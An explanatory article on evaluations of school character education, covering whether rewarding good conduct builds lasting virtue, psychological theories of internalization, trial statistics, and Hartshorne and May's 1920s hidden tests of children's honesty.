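# Evaluations of school character education and whether rewarding good conduct builds lasting virtue

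## What character education is and how lasting virtue could be recognized

Character education is schooling that aims to develop moral qualities such as honesty, responsibility and care for others. Schools pursue it through lessons, stories, assemblies, codes of conduct and the example teachers set. Many also praise and reward pupils who behave well, hoping that a child who first behaves well for approval or a prize will come to value good conduct for its own sake.

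*Raise Hand*, a teaching aid from Autism Internet Modules for adults who work with autistic learners, includes a reward card for a pupil who shouts out answers in class. The pupil raises a hand, waits quietly for the adult to call on them, speaks, and puts a check mark on the card. Five checks with no more than two shout-outs earn free time. In *Class-Wide Function-Related Intervention Teams (CW-FIT)* (2023), the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's service for judging education research, reviews a similar program for whole classes. It reports that teachers usually divide the class into small teams and check behavior at regular intervals. A team scores a point when all its members are showing the target skills, which may include getting the teacher's attention appropriately. Teams that reach the goal choose a reward such as a snack or extra recess.

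Rewarded conduct is good behavior that an adult follows with praise, points, prizes or another benefit in order to encourage it. Suppose a pupil has a card that earns free time for waiting to speak, and within two weeks the pupil waits. The lesson is quieter, but the school wanted a considerate child who lets classmates finish because they also have something to say. The quiet is weak evidence of that, since the pupil may be waiting only to earn free time.

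### What counts as character education

The What Works Clearinghouse defines character as people's moral and ethical qualities and the way these show in emotion, reasoning and behavior. It set two main conditions for including a school program in its review of character education. The program had to promote values that apply across many situations, which excluded courses solely about drug use or settling quarrels. It also had to devote most or all of its lessons or activities to teaching those values, directly or through role models and literature. The values could concern the self (courage, perseverance), other people (respect, fairness) or society (citizenship, justice), but a program had to teach more than one. A program that met the conditions counted even if its developers called it something other than character education.

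The clearinghouse also distinguished comprehensive programs from modular ones. A comprehensive program tries to change the school as a community through the curriculum, discipline and after-school activities, and it involves teachers, parents and pupils in the design. A modular program is self-contained, such as a set of lessons or a visiting speaker, though it can still reach the whole school if every pupil takes the lessons. Researchers can test a set of lessons by giving it to one classroom and withholding it from the classroom next door, but they cannot limit a comprehensive program to some classrooms because it aims to change the whole school. If a comprehensive program succeeds, they also cannot easily tell which of its parts were responsible. Either kind can include rewards, since the clearinghouse counts awards and recognition ceremonies among the practices of character education.

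Social and emotional learning covers much of the same ground. CASEL (2020), an organization that promotes it in schools, defines it as the process through which people acquire the knowledge, skills and attitudes to manage emotions, feel empathy, maintain relationships and make "responsible and caring decisions". Elias, Parker and colleagues (2007), in *Social and Emotional Learning, Moral Education, and Character Education*, write that moral education focuses on values, while social and emotional learning focuses on skills and attitudes. They also explain why the two overlap in practice. In an exercise they describe, groups of educators or parents each picture a real child they would call responsible, respectful or honest, and write down why. Their answers depend on skills, since responsibility requires keeping track of time and tasks, and honesty requires self-awareness and clear communication.

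Peterson and Arthur, in *Viewing Social Emotional Learning through a Character Education Lens*, accept that the fields overlap but object that social and emotional learning has no account of the good that its skills should serve. The objection has some force, because a child who reads other people's feelings accurately can use that skill to comfort or manipulate them. Still, a definition of social and emotional learning that mentions caring decisions is hardly value-neutral, and the difference between the fields seems to be more a matter of emphasis than Peterson and Arthur allow.

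Behavior management has a more modest aim. *Teacher-Delivered Behavioral Interventions in Grades K–5* (Lane, Baldy and colleagues, 2024) recommends praise and rewards so that pupils show "expected behavior" and the class can get on with learning. Its examples of praiseworthy behavior include getting out a textbook, which is not a virtue, and sharing crayons, which is closer to one. Positive behavioral interventions and supports (PBIS) is a framework that extends the approach to whole schools. Center on PBIS's *What is PBIS?* lists practices for all pupils, including teaching expectations explicitly and acknowledging pupils who meet them. The hand-raising card comes from behavior management, but it becomes part of character education when a school uses it to teach consideration.

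Research has often mixed character education with related fields. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Social and Character Development* program, a group of federally funded trials, included schoolwide programs that used character education, violence prevention, social and emotional learning or behavior management, and it used the same core set of outcome measures for all of them. Readers of a trial with "character" in its title therefore have to check what the schools taught.

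### Three outcomes that look alike

A pupil may behave well while a reward is on offer, continue to behave well after the reward has stopped, or value the conduct for itself. These three can look identical to a teacher, and much confusion about rewards comes from taking evidence for one as evidence for another.

Maintenance means that good behavior continues after the training or its rewards have ended. *Promoting Generalization*, a Binghamton University handout on behavioral teaching, defines it as the child still showing the behavior without the intervention. Transfer means that the behavior appears in situations unlike those in which the child learned it. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, which looks back on a 1977 review by Stokes and Donald Baer, Stokes wrote that behavior does not always spread in these ways automatically and that practitioners often have to plan for it.

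One way of planning listed in the Binghamton handout is to teach behavior that will be naturally rewarded after the program ends. A pupil who waits to speak may find that classmates become friendlier, which may keep the pupil doing it long after the card is gone. That is good for everyone, but the pupil may still be doing it for the sake of a reward. Lane and colleagues make a similar point to reassure teachers who fear that constant praise will damage motivation. They argue that as pupils meet expectations, they begin to enjoy what naturally follows, such as the good feeling of finishing work on time or the company of their peers. Lane and colleagues call this intrinsic motivation, but it may fall short of intrinsic value, which requires caring about a thing for itself and not only as a means to something else.

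Lasting virtue is a stable disposition to act well for its own sake, even when nobody rewards or sees the act, or when it requires sacrifice. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that people act justly or temperately only if they know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a "firm and unchangeable character". He compared this with grammar, where someone can produce a correct sentence by chance or at another person's suggestion without being a grammarian. A reward card is a suggestion of this sort. Yet Aristotle also thought that people become just by doing just acts, so prompted practice may still be useful, and later theories differ over how it might develop into virtue.

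The Jubilee Centre (2022), a research center at the University of Birmingham that works in Aristotle's tradition, wants pupils to learn to act "for the right reasons". It breaks each virtue into seven components: perception, knowledge and understanding, emotion, identity, motivation, reasoning, and action. A pupil can be strong in one and weak in another, so a program may improve what pupils know about honesty without making them more honest. The What Works Clearinghouse likewise described character education as teaching pupils to understand values, care about them and act on them. Its rules of evidence were looser than this definition, since a study could qualify by measuring only behavior, or even only academic performance. A study could also stop measuring on the last day of the program, although the clearinghouse expected the benefits to last longer.

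### Four tests

Researchers can't observe a pupil's motives directly, but they can change the situation so that a pupil with other motives would probably act differently. They can withdraw the reward, remove the observer, change the setting or make good conduct require more sacrifice.

To withdraw the reward, the teacher takes the card away and counts shout-outs over the following month. If they come back, the improvement depended on the free time. Teachers seldom run this test cleanly in ordinary classrooms. Lane and colleagues advise them to praise less often as pupils improve but never to stop entirely, which is sensible for teaching but leaves researchers no unrewarded period to study. Some studies of the team game do include withdrawal phases, in which the teacher goes back to teaching as before, but these are meant to test whether the game caused the improvement. Researchers can conclude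 that it did if behavior slips when the game stops and recovers when it resumes. That slip also shows that the improvement did not last without the game.

A pupil who behaves well only when the teacher is watching probably wants approval or fears a reprimand. To test for lasting virtue, the teacher can leave the room, but someone must still find out what the pupil did without the pupil suspecting it. Researchers have been devising ways to do this since the 1920s.

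A pupil who raises a hand and waits to speak in class may have learned to consider others, or may have learned only a classroom routine. Observing the pupil where the hand-raising rule does not apply, such as at a birthday party or in conversation with a younger child who is slow to find words, tests which they have learned. A pupil who has learned to consider others still has a reason to wait there, even without the routine.

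Another sign of virtue is behaving well when it is hard to do so. Waiting is easy when a pupil loses nothing by it, but harder when it shortens recess or lets a rival who shouts out get the credit for an answer the pupil knew. Aristotle thought virtue was always concerned with what is harder, and he took the pleasure or pain that accompanies an act as a further sign of character. A person who abstains from bodily pleasures and delights in abstaining is temperate, while one who abstains and resents it is self-indulgent. Aristotle would therefore still have doubts about a pupil who gave up five minutes of recess resentfully.

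Passing all four tests supports the conclusion that a pupil values the conduct for itself, but does not prove it. The pupil may suspect a hidden observer, hope for a good reputation, or act from a habit broad enough to cover the new setting. The tests are most informative together, because an unrewarded, unobserved act that requires sacrifice in an unfamiliar place has the fewest other explanations. Failing a test does not prove that a pupil doesn't value the conduct, either. A seven-year-old may care about classmates and still blurt out the answer, and Elias and colleagues note that children sometimes want to do the right thing but do not know how, or do not believe they can. Questionnaires on which pupils rate their own kindness do not include any of the four tests. The Jubilee Centre calls measuring character "extremely difficult" and urges caution with self-reports.

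### Reading the numbers in a trial

To learn whether a program makes pupils more considerate, researchers have to compare groups. A trial might include 14 schools with 50 third-graders each, or 700 pupils in all, and randomly assign seven schools to the program while the other seven carry on as before. This is a cluster-randomized trial, which assigns whole schools or classes by chance instead of individual pupils. The federal trials of the Institute of Education Sciences used this design, with 12 to 18 schools at each site. It suits a schoolwide program and makes comparison pupils less likely to pick up the lessons from friends. But pupils in the same school share teachers, neighborhoods and one another's company, so the fiftieth pupil in a school adds less information than the first. If 5 percent of the variation in behavior lies between schools, statisticians divide the 700 by 1 + (50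 − 1) × 0.05, or 3.45. The trial then provides about as much information as one that assigned 203 pupils individually.

In a hypothetical trial, teachers rate how considerate each pupil is at the end of the year. Program schools average 52 points and comparison schools 50, with a standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread around the average, of 10. The effect size is the difference divided by the standard deviation, here 2/10 = 0.2. Researchers write it as d, or as g when they correct it for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, the average program pupil scores higher than about 58 percent of comparison pupils. Effect sizes let readers compare trials that used different scales, but they don't show what those scales measured. An effect of 0.2 on behavior under reward therefore means something very different from an effect of 0.2 on behavior that no one could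 see.

Intention-to-treat analysis keeps every pupil in the group to which they were randomly assigned, even if they miss the program. If, in another trial, 60 of 100 program pupils attend the lessons and average 54 points, while the 40 who stay away average 44, the whole group averages 50. If the comparison group also averages 50, the estimated effect is zero. An analyst who dropped the absentees would report a gain of 4 points, which may only reflect differences between the pupils who attended and those who didn't. Keeping everyone does dilute the effect on those who attended. If the lessons added 5 points for the 60 who attended and nothing for the rest, the estimate would be 3 points, which is the average effect of offering the program.

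Pupils who leave the study altogether pose a different problem, because researchers can no longer measure them. If a study loses more than 20 percent of its sample, or if the loss rates of its two groups differ by more than 7 percentage points, the What Works Clearinghouse asks for evidence that the pupils remaining in each group were alike at the start.

Chance alone would make any seven schools differ somewhat from another seven. By convention, a result is statistically significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5 percent of the time when the program has no effect. In the 14-school trial, a difference of at least 0.2 in either direction would occur by chance about one time in six, so the result is not significant. An analyst who ignored the schools and treated the 700 pupils as independent would calculate a probability below one in a hundred and conclude that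 the program worked.

The 14-school trial therefore produced a null result, an estimate that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This does not show that the program failed. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from about −0.1 to 0.5, or from slight harm to a benefit that most schools would welcome. A trial like this is also too small to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect below about 0.4. When the average effect across good studies is not significant, the What Works Clearinghouse rates the effects "uncertain" rather than zero. A much larger trial that estimated an effect of 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09, would also yield a null result, but it would be strong evidence against any benefit larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation on the outcome it measured.

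## Theories of how rewarded conduct might come to be valued for itself

Philosophers and psychologists have long tried to explain how a child who first behaves well for a reward might come to value behaving well for its own sake. They disagree most about what happens when the reward stops. Some expect the child to have become attached to the good behavior by then, some expect the behavior to fade, and others think the outcome depends on how the child understands the reward.

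An example makes the theories easier to compare. Mina, who is five, keeps the building blocks to herself when she starts school. Her teacher begins to praise her every day for sharing them. Within a few weeks she shares them daily, and in January the teacher stops praising her for it.

### Means that become ends

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that people ultimately desire only happiness, so he had to explain why some seem to desire virtue for its own sake. He held that people at first want virtue only as a means to happiness, but come to associate the two and want virtue itself, until it becomes part of their happiness. He compared virtue to money, which is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles". People want money for what it buys, yet some come to love it intensely for itself. In the same way, Mina at first shares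 because praise pleases her, she comes to associate that pleasure with sharing, and by January she enjoys sharing enough to continue without praise.

G. E. Moore, in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), found a "naked and glaring contradiction" in Mill's argument. Mill had claimed that pleasure is the only desirable thing because it is the only thing people desire, and then admitted that they also desire virtue and money. Mill answered that people desire these things as parts of happiness. This answer is strained if happiness consists of pleasure, since a coin is not a pleasure. But Moore's objection damages Mill's hedonism more than his psychology, because it does not refute the observation that people can come to want something for itself that they first wanted as a means.

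A teacher has a more practical reason for doubt, which is that the miser's money can still buy things. His love of it does not show that people go on valuing a means after it stops working. A miser whose currency had become worthless would be a closer parallel to Mina in January.

The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that attachments survive in such cases. An adult's motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, and any remaining tie is "historical, not functional". A sailor who went to sea to earn a living may become a wealthy banker and still long for the sea. A good workman can't do a slipshod job even when careful work earns no praise and costs him money. Allport's example closest to moral conduct is a mother who looks after an unwanted child because she fears the law or the neighbors' criticism. She comes to love the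 child through caring for it, and later stands by it even when it brings her only trouble. If Mina's sharing develops like this, she will no longer need the praise that started it.

Much of Allport's evidence consists of everyday cases like these. He also reports that industrial workers who speed up for special incentives keep up the pace after the incentives end. That would be more useful evidence, but he cites no study for it.

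The psychologist William McDougall had already objected to an earlier version of the idea. If activities can acquire a driving force of their own, he argued, perfected habits should drive people hardest, yet people walk to get somewhere and dress to go out. Allport thought the criticism fair and narrowed his claim to unfinished skills and interests. A learner is eager to master driving, he replied, but once driving is automatic it only serves other purposes. He thought art, science, religion and love last as interests because nobody ever completes them.

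This reply is awkward for schools, which often want good conduct to become automatic. It implies that if Mina shares as routinely as she hangs up her coat, she needs some motive besides the routine to keep sharing. Sharing could become the kind of interest Allport describes if it still gave her something to work out, such as who has waited longest or what to do about the last block. Allport gives no way to predict which means will become ends, and he uses the same principle to explain misers and phobias.

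### Effort that becomes easier to bear

In *Learned Industriousness* (1992), Robert Eisenberger proposed a mechanism that researchers can test more directly. He argued that high effort is normally unpleasant, but when a reward repeatedly follows hard work, the sensation of effort acquires some reward value and becomes less unpleasant. Different tasks produce similar sensations of effort, so the person then works harder at other tasks too. In one experiment he describes, some rats received food after every fifteenth run down an alley and others after every run. All the rats then learned to press a lever for food. When the lever stopped producing food, the rats that had worked harder in the alley pressed it more.

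The same process can teach idleness, because rewards for low effort attach value to low effort. If Mina's teacher praised her for handing over blocks she had finished with, she learned that very little effort is enough. If the teacher praised her for giving up blocks she still wanted, giving things up should have become easier to bear, and she should keep doing it for some time without praise.

Eisenberger expected the effect to depend on the setting as well. College students wrote longer and better essays for an experimenter who had earlier demanded more of them than for one who had demanded less. Mina might likewise try less hard when her demanding teacher is away. Varied practice should help, since students who had trained on three kinds of difficult task wrote better essays than students who had done the same amount of training on only one.

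He also applied the theory to honesty, reasoning that cheating is often a way to avoid effort. In an experiment he ran with Masterson, college students saw the answers to nearly impossible anagrams and then marked whether they had solved them, so lying was easy. Most lied, but those who had first worked on difficult problems made fewer false claims than those who had worked on easy problems or none.

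Howard Rachlin suggested a simpler explanation, that people and animals learn a general rule that persistence is rewarded. Eisenberger accepted that such a rule might play a part but gave two reasons why it could not be the whole explanation. First, rats that had to press a lever harder, but not more often or for longer, afterward ran more in an alley. Second, effort training made children more likely to choose the harder, better-rewarded of two options even when they already knew the effort and reward each involved, and so had nothing new to learn from a rule about what is rewarded.

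The theory has a larger gap as an account of virtue, because a child who has learned to tolerate effort can use that tolerance for any purpose. Mina may share when sharing is hard, or she may work patiently to get all the blocks for herself. Industriousness would help her do what she thinks is right, but it gives her no reason to care about the other children.

### When nothing replaces the praise

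Behaviorists explain conduct by its consequences. B. F. Skinner held that all learned behavior is a function of reinforcement, meaning consequences that make the behavior more frequent (summarized in Deci and Ryan, 2000, *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits*). If praise kept a child sharing, she should share less and less once it stops, a decline psychologists call extinction.

How quickly the behavior fades once rewards stop depends on how regularly they came. Behavior that was rewarded only some of the time usually outlasts behavior that was rewarded every time. Eisenberger describes this finding as one of the best documented in research on animal learning. A child who has often shared without being praised has had practice in continuing without praise. Mina's teacher praised her every day, which on this view was a poor way to make her sharing last.

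Sharing can continue after the rewards stop if natural rewards replace them, as friendlier classmates might do for the pupil with the hand-raising card. *Choosing Wisely*, a guide from ABA International, an association of behavior analysts, gives the example of preschoolers whom Baer and Wolf taught to greet people, at first on the teacher's instructions. Sharing may bring Mina thanks, company and a turn with someone else's toys, and she will probably keep sharing for as long as the other children respond. The guide gives less reason to expect good conduct to carry over to new settings. In a study by Meichenbaum and colleagues, paying pupils to stay on task in the afternoon improved their morning behavior only after the researchers paid them in the morning too.

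Allport's workman is a difficulty for this account because he persists with no visible reward. Allport expected behaviorists to reply that some unnoticed cue sets off the old behavior, as fine weather might make an angler want to fish because he has usually fished in the sun. He objected that this reply makes people's interests depend too much on chance, whereas people with a strong interest seek out whatever is connected with it. Behaviorists can give a better reply by naming the natural reward in advance. If the other children's thanks keep Mina sharing, she should stop sharing with a child who never thanks her. But a behaviorist who identifies a hidden reward only after seeing what she does has not predicted her behavior.

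### How the child explains her own sharing

Other psychologists have argued that a reward also affects what a child believes about her own motives. *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior*, on opentextbc.ca, outlines Daryl Bem's self-perception theory for students. The theory holds that people who are unsure of their attitudes infer them from their behavior, much as they would infer another person's. Mina notices that she shares every day and concludes that she does it for the daily praise, which is an obvious reason. She loses that reason when the praise stops in January. If nobody had praised her, she might have concluded that she likes sharing.

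This reasoning also predicts the overjustification effect, a fall in interest in an activity after someone introduces and then withdraws an expected reward for it. Suppose Mina had enjoyed sharing before she came to school. The praise gives her another explanation for why she shares, and she comes to discount her enjoyment. When the praise ends, she shares less than she did before it began. Extinction alone would only return her to her starting point, so to tell the two apart, researchers need to know how much a child shared before the rewards began.

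Praise may be less harmful than prizes. Deci and Ryan report that money lowered people's interest in activities they already found interesting, while positive feedback tended to raise it, as long as people felt responsible for their success and did not feel controlled. Henderlong and Lepper, in *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation*, conclude that praise can increase motivation, reduce it or leave it unchanged. They think it helps most when children find it sincere and when it credits something they can control, supports their autonomy and does not compare them too much with others. For example, "You noticed that Sam had no blocks" meets these conditions better than "You share better than anyone in the class".

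Eisenberger and Judy Cameron argued in 1996 that the harm done by rewards was largely a myth. Deci and Ryan respond with a later analysis of 128 studies, which they conducted with Richard Koestner. It found that tangible rewards reduced intrinsic motivation when they depended on doing the activity. Deci and Ryan call the earlier analysis "fatally flawed", though they are not neutral judges. Even if they are right, the finding concerns activities that people already enjoyed. Mina did not want to share in the first place, so the praise could do little to reduce her interest in sharing.

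Supporters of self-perception theory also acknowledge a limit to it. Bem and McConnell, quoted in Greenwald (1975), say that people infer attitudes from behavior only when inner cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". If Mina feels a pang whenever she hands over a block, she already knows that she dislikes it. According to cognitive dissonance theory, a rival account, people feel discomfort when they act against their attitudes and may change the attitudes to relieve it. Greenwald writes that when the original attitude is clear in someone's mind, dissonance theory predicts more change and self-perception theory predicts less.

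Attribution accounts, which concern how people explain conduct, apply similar reasoning to how new values form. On these accounts, a child who behaves well without enough outside pressure to explain it will conclude that she wanted to, so an adult should use just enough pressure to get the good behavior. A few quiet words from the teacher might therefore do Mina more lasting good than daily applause. The teacher can also supply the explanation by telling Mina that she is someone who likes to share. *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior* reports that telling second graders they were good at math or motivated to do well in it worked better than persuasion, although reinforcement also did well.

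Grusec and Goodnow (1994), in *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values*, questioned whether an adult's technique alone determines whether a child internalizes a value. They gave more weight to whether the child understands and accepts the adult's message. *Beyond Cognition* (1994), a commentary on their article, objects that such a model best suits middle childhood and adolescence, and that emotional reactions and an emerging sense of self also matter in younger children. The objection applies to attribution accounts too, since a five-year-old may not reason about the causes of her own conduct. Defenders of those accounts can reply that an adult can give her the explanation, but she still has to believe it.

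### From outside control to a value of one's own

Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory treats internalization, the process by which a person comes to accept as her own a rule she first followed for outside reasons, as a matter of degree. Under external regulation, Mina shares to get praise, and Deci and Ryan expect her sharing to last poorly once the praise ends and to carry over poorly to new situations. Under introjected regulation, she shares to feel proud of herself or to avoid guilt. Ryan and Connell (1989) describe this as a halfway stage in which a person has taken in the rule but still feels pressure and conflict. Sharing at this stage should last longer than under external regulation but remain unstable. Under identified regulation, Mina accepts that sharing matters, and under integrated regulation, she has also reconciled it with her other values, such as being a good friend.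 Deci and Ryan expect conduct to last better at these two later stages.

Whether a child comes to value a rule as her own depends on how well three psychological needs are met. Competence is the need to feel effective, relatedness is the need for connection with others, and autonomy is the need to experience one's actions as one's own. A child who feels close to her teacher and understands how to share may take in the rule but follow it out of guilt. To make it fully her own, she also needs the freedom to think about it and accept or modify it. Constant praise can undermine that freedom if she feels the teacher is using it to control her.

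A skeptic could object that much of the evidence comes from questionnaires about people's reasons, and that a guilty child and a convinced one may behave alike. Deci and Ryan acknowledge that pupils who gave introjected reasons for schoolwork and pupils who gave identified ones both reported trying hard, although the first group tended to be more anxious and the second to enjoy school more. Their best reply is a 1994 experiment by Deci and colleagues, who gave people a dull task and varied whether they explained its purpose, acknowledged that it was boring and emphasized choice. Each of these increased how long people continued when they were free to stop. When at least two were present, people who continued longer also valued and enjoyed the task more, but when one or none was present, those who continued longer enjoyed it less and felt less free. This suggests that persistence after the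 pressure ends can come from guilt as well as from conviction.

Deci and Ryan's term "intrinsic motivation" can mislead readers interested in virtue, because it means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable. They classify even integrated conduct as extrinsic because it serves a further end. Mina might give up the last block without enjoying it, because she cares about the child who has none. Deci and Ryan would not call that intrinsic motivation, but her concern for the other child could still be an intrinsic value.

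### Predictions for the praised child

In the table, the absent observer is the teacher who used to praise Mina, and the new setting is a party with children she has never met. Many entries are inferences from the mechanisms because few of the theorists discussed such cases.

| Theory | The praise ends | The teacher is absent | At the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | She continues if sharing has become pleasant in itself | She continues | She shares if the pleasure extends to new companions |
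| Functional autonomy | She continues if sharing is still a live interest, but not if it is only a routine | No change | She looks for chances to share |
| Learned industriousness | She persists for a time if the praise followed hard sharing | She may make less effort if the teacher was her cue for it | She tolerates effort better, especially after varied practice |
| Extinction | She soon stops unless other children reward her | She shares only if other children respond | She shares only if similar rewards follow |
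| Self-perception and overjustification | She stops, and falls below her starting level if she used to enjoy sharing | She sees little reason to share | She shares little unless she expects praise |
| Attribution | She continues if she credits herself, and stops if she credits the praise | Same as when the praise ends | She shares if she sees herself as a sharer everywhere |
| Self-determination | She stops if she shared for praise, wavers if she shared from guilt, and continues if she accepts the value | Guilt may keep her sharing, and conviction should | She is most likely to share if the value is integrated |

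## Direct tests of children's honesty since the 1920s

Between 1924 and 1929, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May of Teachers College, Columbia University, secretly recorded what thousands of schoolchildren did when they had a chance to cheat, lie, steal or help others. Their project was called the Character Education Inquiry. Moral codes and character clubs were common in American schools at the time, and a businessman had offered $20,000 for the best method of character education in public schools, but very little was known about whether any method worked.

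In a dissertation on the Inquiry, Fairchild (2006) lists the 23 groups of pupils who took part in its study of deceit. They came from places including a suburb with very rich and very poor families, an orphanage, a crowded city school for the children of recent immigrants, and several private schools. The groups totaled 10,865 pupils, mostly in grades 5 to 8, who spent an average of four hours each on the tests. The full set of tests gave pupils 22 opportunities to cheat in classroom work, four in athletic contests, two in party games and one in homework. It also included 46 questions that they could answer falsely and three chances to steal.

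### Hidden records of what pupils did

Hartshorne and May first tried to catch cheats by giving neighboring pupils slightly different versions of a test, so that anyone who copied would copy wrong answers. They dropped the method because, even with a seating plan, they could not be sure who had copied.

Letting pupils grade themselves worked better. In one test, pupils were given 120 words, such as "blunt" and "astute", and chose which of five other words was closest in meaning to each. The researchers collected the papers and secretly recorded every answer. At a later session, they returned the papers with an answer key and told the pupils to score their own work. A proctor had replaced the teacher and left the pupils unsupervised while they did this. The researchers then compared the papers with their record to find any answers that pupils had changed or added to raise their scores.

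Another test treated improbable success as a sign of cheating. Pupils tried to complete puzzles with their eyes closed, and the researchers calculated that the chance of completing one wooden block puzzle three times in a row without looking was 1 in 4,096. To test for stealing, they gave each pupil a numbered box of puzzles that also contained a dime, which appeared to belong to a puzzle the class was not going to use. The pupils returned their boxes to a large container at the front of the room, and the researchers then checked which boxes were missing their dimes.

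The School Kit Test measured generosity. Each pupil received a pencil case with ten articles, as a present from a friend of the school. The teacher said that the pupils could keep everything, but that some might like to give things to children who had none. Everyone returned an envelope, even if it was empty, so a pupil could keep the whole kit without classmates noticing. The researchers had marked the articles so they could trace each gift.

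These methods applied three of the four tests of lasting virtue described earlier by removing the observer, changing the setting and making good conduct require a sacrifice. They did not apply the fourth, which is to withdraw a reward for good conduct, so they could not show whether rewarded honesty lasts.

Supervision greatly affects how much pupils cheat. Time's *Cheater Children* reported on May's study of 245 pupils at a Manhattan public school. Only 3 percent cheated when instructors watched them so closely that cheating was almost impossible. When the instructors left the room or stopped paying attention, pupils began passing notes. An evaluator who saw only the supervised exam would have thought the pupils were very honest.

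The tests raised an ethical problem because some of them deceived children. One of Hartshorne and May's ten criteria for a good test was that the examiner should avoid deceiving the pupil. Secret copies and marked pencils hardly met that standard, and the two men admitted that no technique satisfied all ten criteria.

### Whether honesty is one trait

Teachers who try to build honesty usually assume that it will transfer from the classroom to home and play. William Kilpatrick, a professor at Teachers College, defended that view at a 1928 conference. May argued there that habits are specific and transfer only between situations that share elements.

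The Inquiry's results seemed to support May's view. Different kinds of deception test typically correlated at only about 0.2 to 0.3, on a scale where 0 means two measures are unrelated and 1 means one perfectly predicts the other. A pupil who changed answers on the vocabulary test might well leave the dime in the box. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was not a unified trait. Under their "doctrine of specificity", a child's conduct depends on the situation, on what the child has learned in similar situations, and on how far the child understands what the act implies.

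According to Fairchild, the Inquiry found no relation between an individual pupil's moral knowledge and conduct, although groups with higher standards tended to behave better. *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (Hartshorne and May, 1927) describes asking pupils whether it was their duty to tell the teacher if they received a higher grade than they deserved. A pupil who said yes could still change the answers on a vocabulary test.

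Low correlations do not prove that children have no character, however. Beckford, in *What Relation, If Any, Is There Between Religious Teachings and Social and Civic Conduct?*, notes that the investigators found many children who did not think they were doing wrong. They had learned that doing well in class was commendable, and cheated to achieve that. A researcher who counts both correcting an answer and taking a dime as dishonesty will record a girl who does only the first as inconsistent, even though she may be following her own principles consistently if she sees the first as harmless and the second as theft.

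The psychologist Roger Burton reanalyzed Hartshorne and May's honesty scores in 1963 and found that children's honesty was more consistent across tests than they had allowed. Children seemed to have some underlying tendency toward honesty, though Burton agreed that nobody could sort them into the honest and the dishonest. Later researchers pointed out that a single act is a poor measure of character, much as one exam question is a poor measure of arithmetic. Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley made this argument in 1983 using the Inquiry's five tests of generosity and cooperation. The tests correlated with one another at about 0.2 on average, but the five combined correlated at about 0.6 with the child's reputation among teachers and classmates.

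Some arithmetic shows how both sides can be right. Suppose any two honesty tests correlate at 0.25. One test then accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in another (0.25 squared). If researchers compare the total from ten such tests with the total from ten others, the expected correlation is (10 × 0.25) / (1 + 9 × 0.25), or about 0.77, so the totals would rank children fairly consistently. But the total from ten tests would correlate at only about 0.44 with one new test, leaving four-fifths of the variation in that test unexplained. A school could therefore make its pupils somewhat more honest on average and still have little idea how a particular pupil would behave on a particular test.

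Even the general tendency may not be moral. The schoolchildren in all the tests knew they were doing tasks for adults, so a wish to please adults or a fear of being caught could produce some of the consistency. Philosophers have also disagreed about what the weak correlations mean for Aristotle's idea of a firm character. John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), took them as evidence that people mostly have narrow traits, such as honesty in exams, and seldom broad ones. Defenders of Aristotle reply that he thought virtue took long practice, so nobody should expect it in most eleven-year-olds. That seems right, but it implies that ordinary schooling had not produced virtue in most pupils by that age. The Inquiry found that any consistency pupils had was there before fifth grade and grew little through eighth.

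### Clubs, Sunday schools and cause

Many of the pupils belonged to organizations that claimed to teach honesty. Fairchild reports that members deceived about as much as other children. According to a review of character education research by ASCD, an American educators' association, the Inquiry likewise found no relationship between membership and honest behavior. Beckford, however, reports from the same volume that members were more deceitful than nonmembers. In one organization, children who had belonged longer and reached a higher rank deceived more.

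This result might worry anyone who hopes that rewards build virtue, since rank is a form of recognition. But Beckford does not name the organization or say whether it gave badges or prizes, and the correlation does not show that the organization did any harm. Children who badly want to succeed may both rise in rank and cheat to improve their test scores, and children who are willing to exaggerate may be promoted more easily.

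Children enrolled in Protestant Sunday schools cheated less than other children, but those who attended regularly were no more honest than those who seldom went. If the lessons had made children more honest, those who attended more should probably have cheated less. Families who enroll their children may differ from other families. Beckford suggests instead that teachers spent so much time repeating material for irregular attenders that nobody made much progress. The Inquiry's data could not distinguish between these explanations because nobody had assigned children to Sunday school at random.

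Hartshorne and May found that more intelligent pupils cheated less, but pupils who already know the answers have less reason to cheat. They also reported that deception runs in families about as strongly as eye color. They took this as a sign of inheritance, but parents can also pass on habits by example.

Hartshorne and May's design was much better at showing that conduct varies with the situation than at showing what a program caused. They could compare the same children's acts in several situations, but to measure a program's effect they would have needed similar groups of children with and without it. They acknowledged that they had run no conclusive experiments on particular forms of teaching, yet wrote that the usual methods of teaching ideals "probably do little good and may do some harm". Their evidence justified doubt about the claims made for moral lessons, but it could not support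 the suggestion of harm. They were less pessimistic about helping than about honesty, because they found that suitable teaching could make pupils help one another more, at least temporarily.

### How later evaluations measured character

Few evaluators of later programs used hidden tests. ASCD describes a program of stories and posters that supporters said had reduced drug abuse and vandalism in as many as 18,000 classrooms, but their only evidence was testimonials. In Los Angeles, evaluators of another program telephoned 25 school administrators, who said that every kind of reported discipline problem had decreased. The evaluators used no comparison schools, and the administrators were judging their own schools.

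By the 2000s the US Department of Education was funding character programs and requiring the recipients to evaluate them. In *Survey of Outcomes Measurement in Research on Character Education Programs*, Person, Moiduddin and colleagues (2009) examined how researchers had measured the results of 36 programs, chosen at random from 68. Studies of 31 programs measured pupil behavior, but this included substance use and disciplinary infractions as well as kindness, and much of the information came from questionnaires.

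The survey found 95 scales, or sets of questions or items combined into one score. Researchers had created 46 of them for their own studies and adapted another 17. Of the 32 ready-made scales, only six appeared in research on more than one program. This makes it hard to tell whether one program improved "responsibility" more than another, because the two studies probably measured different things.

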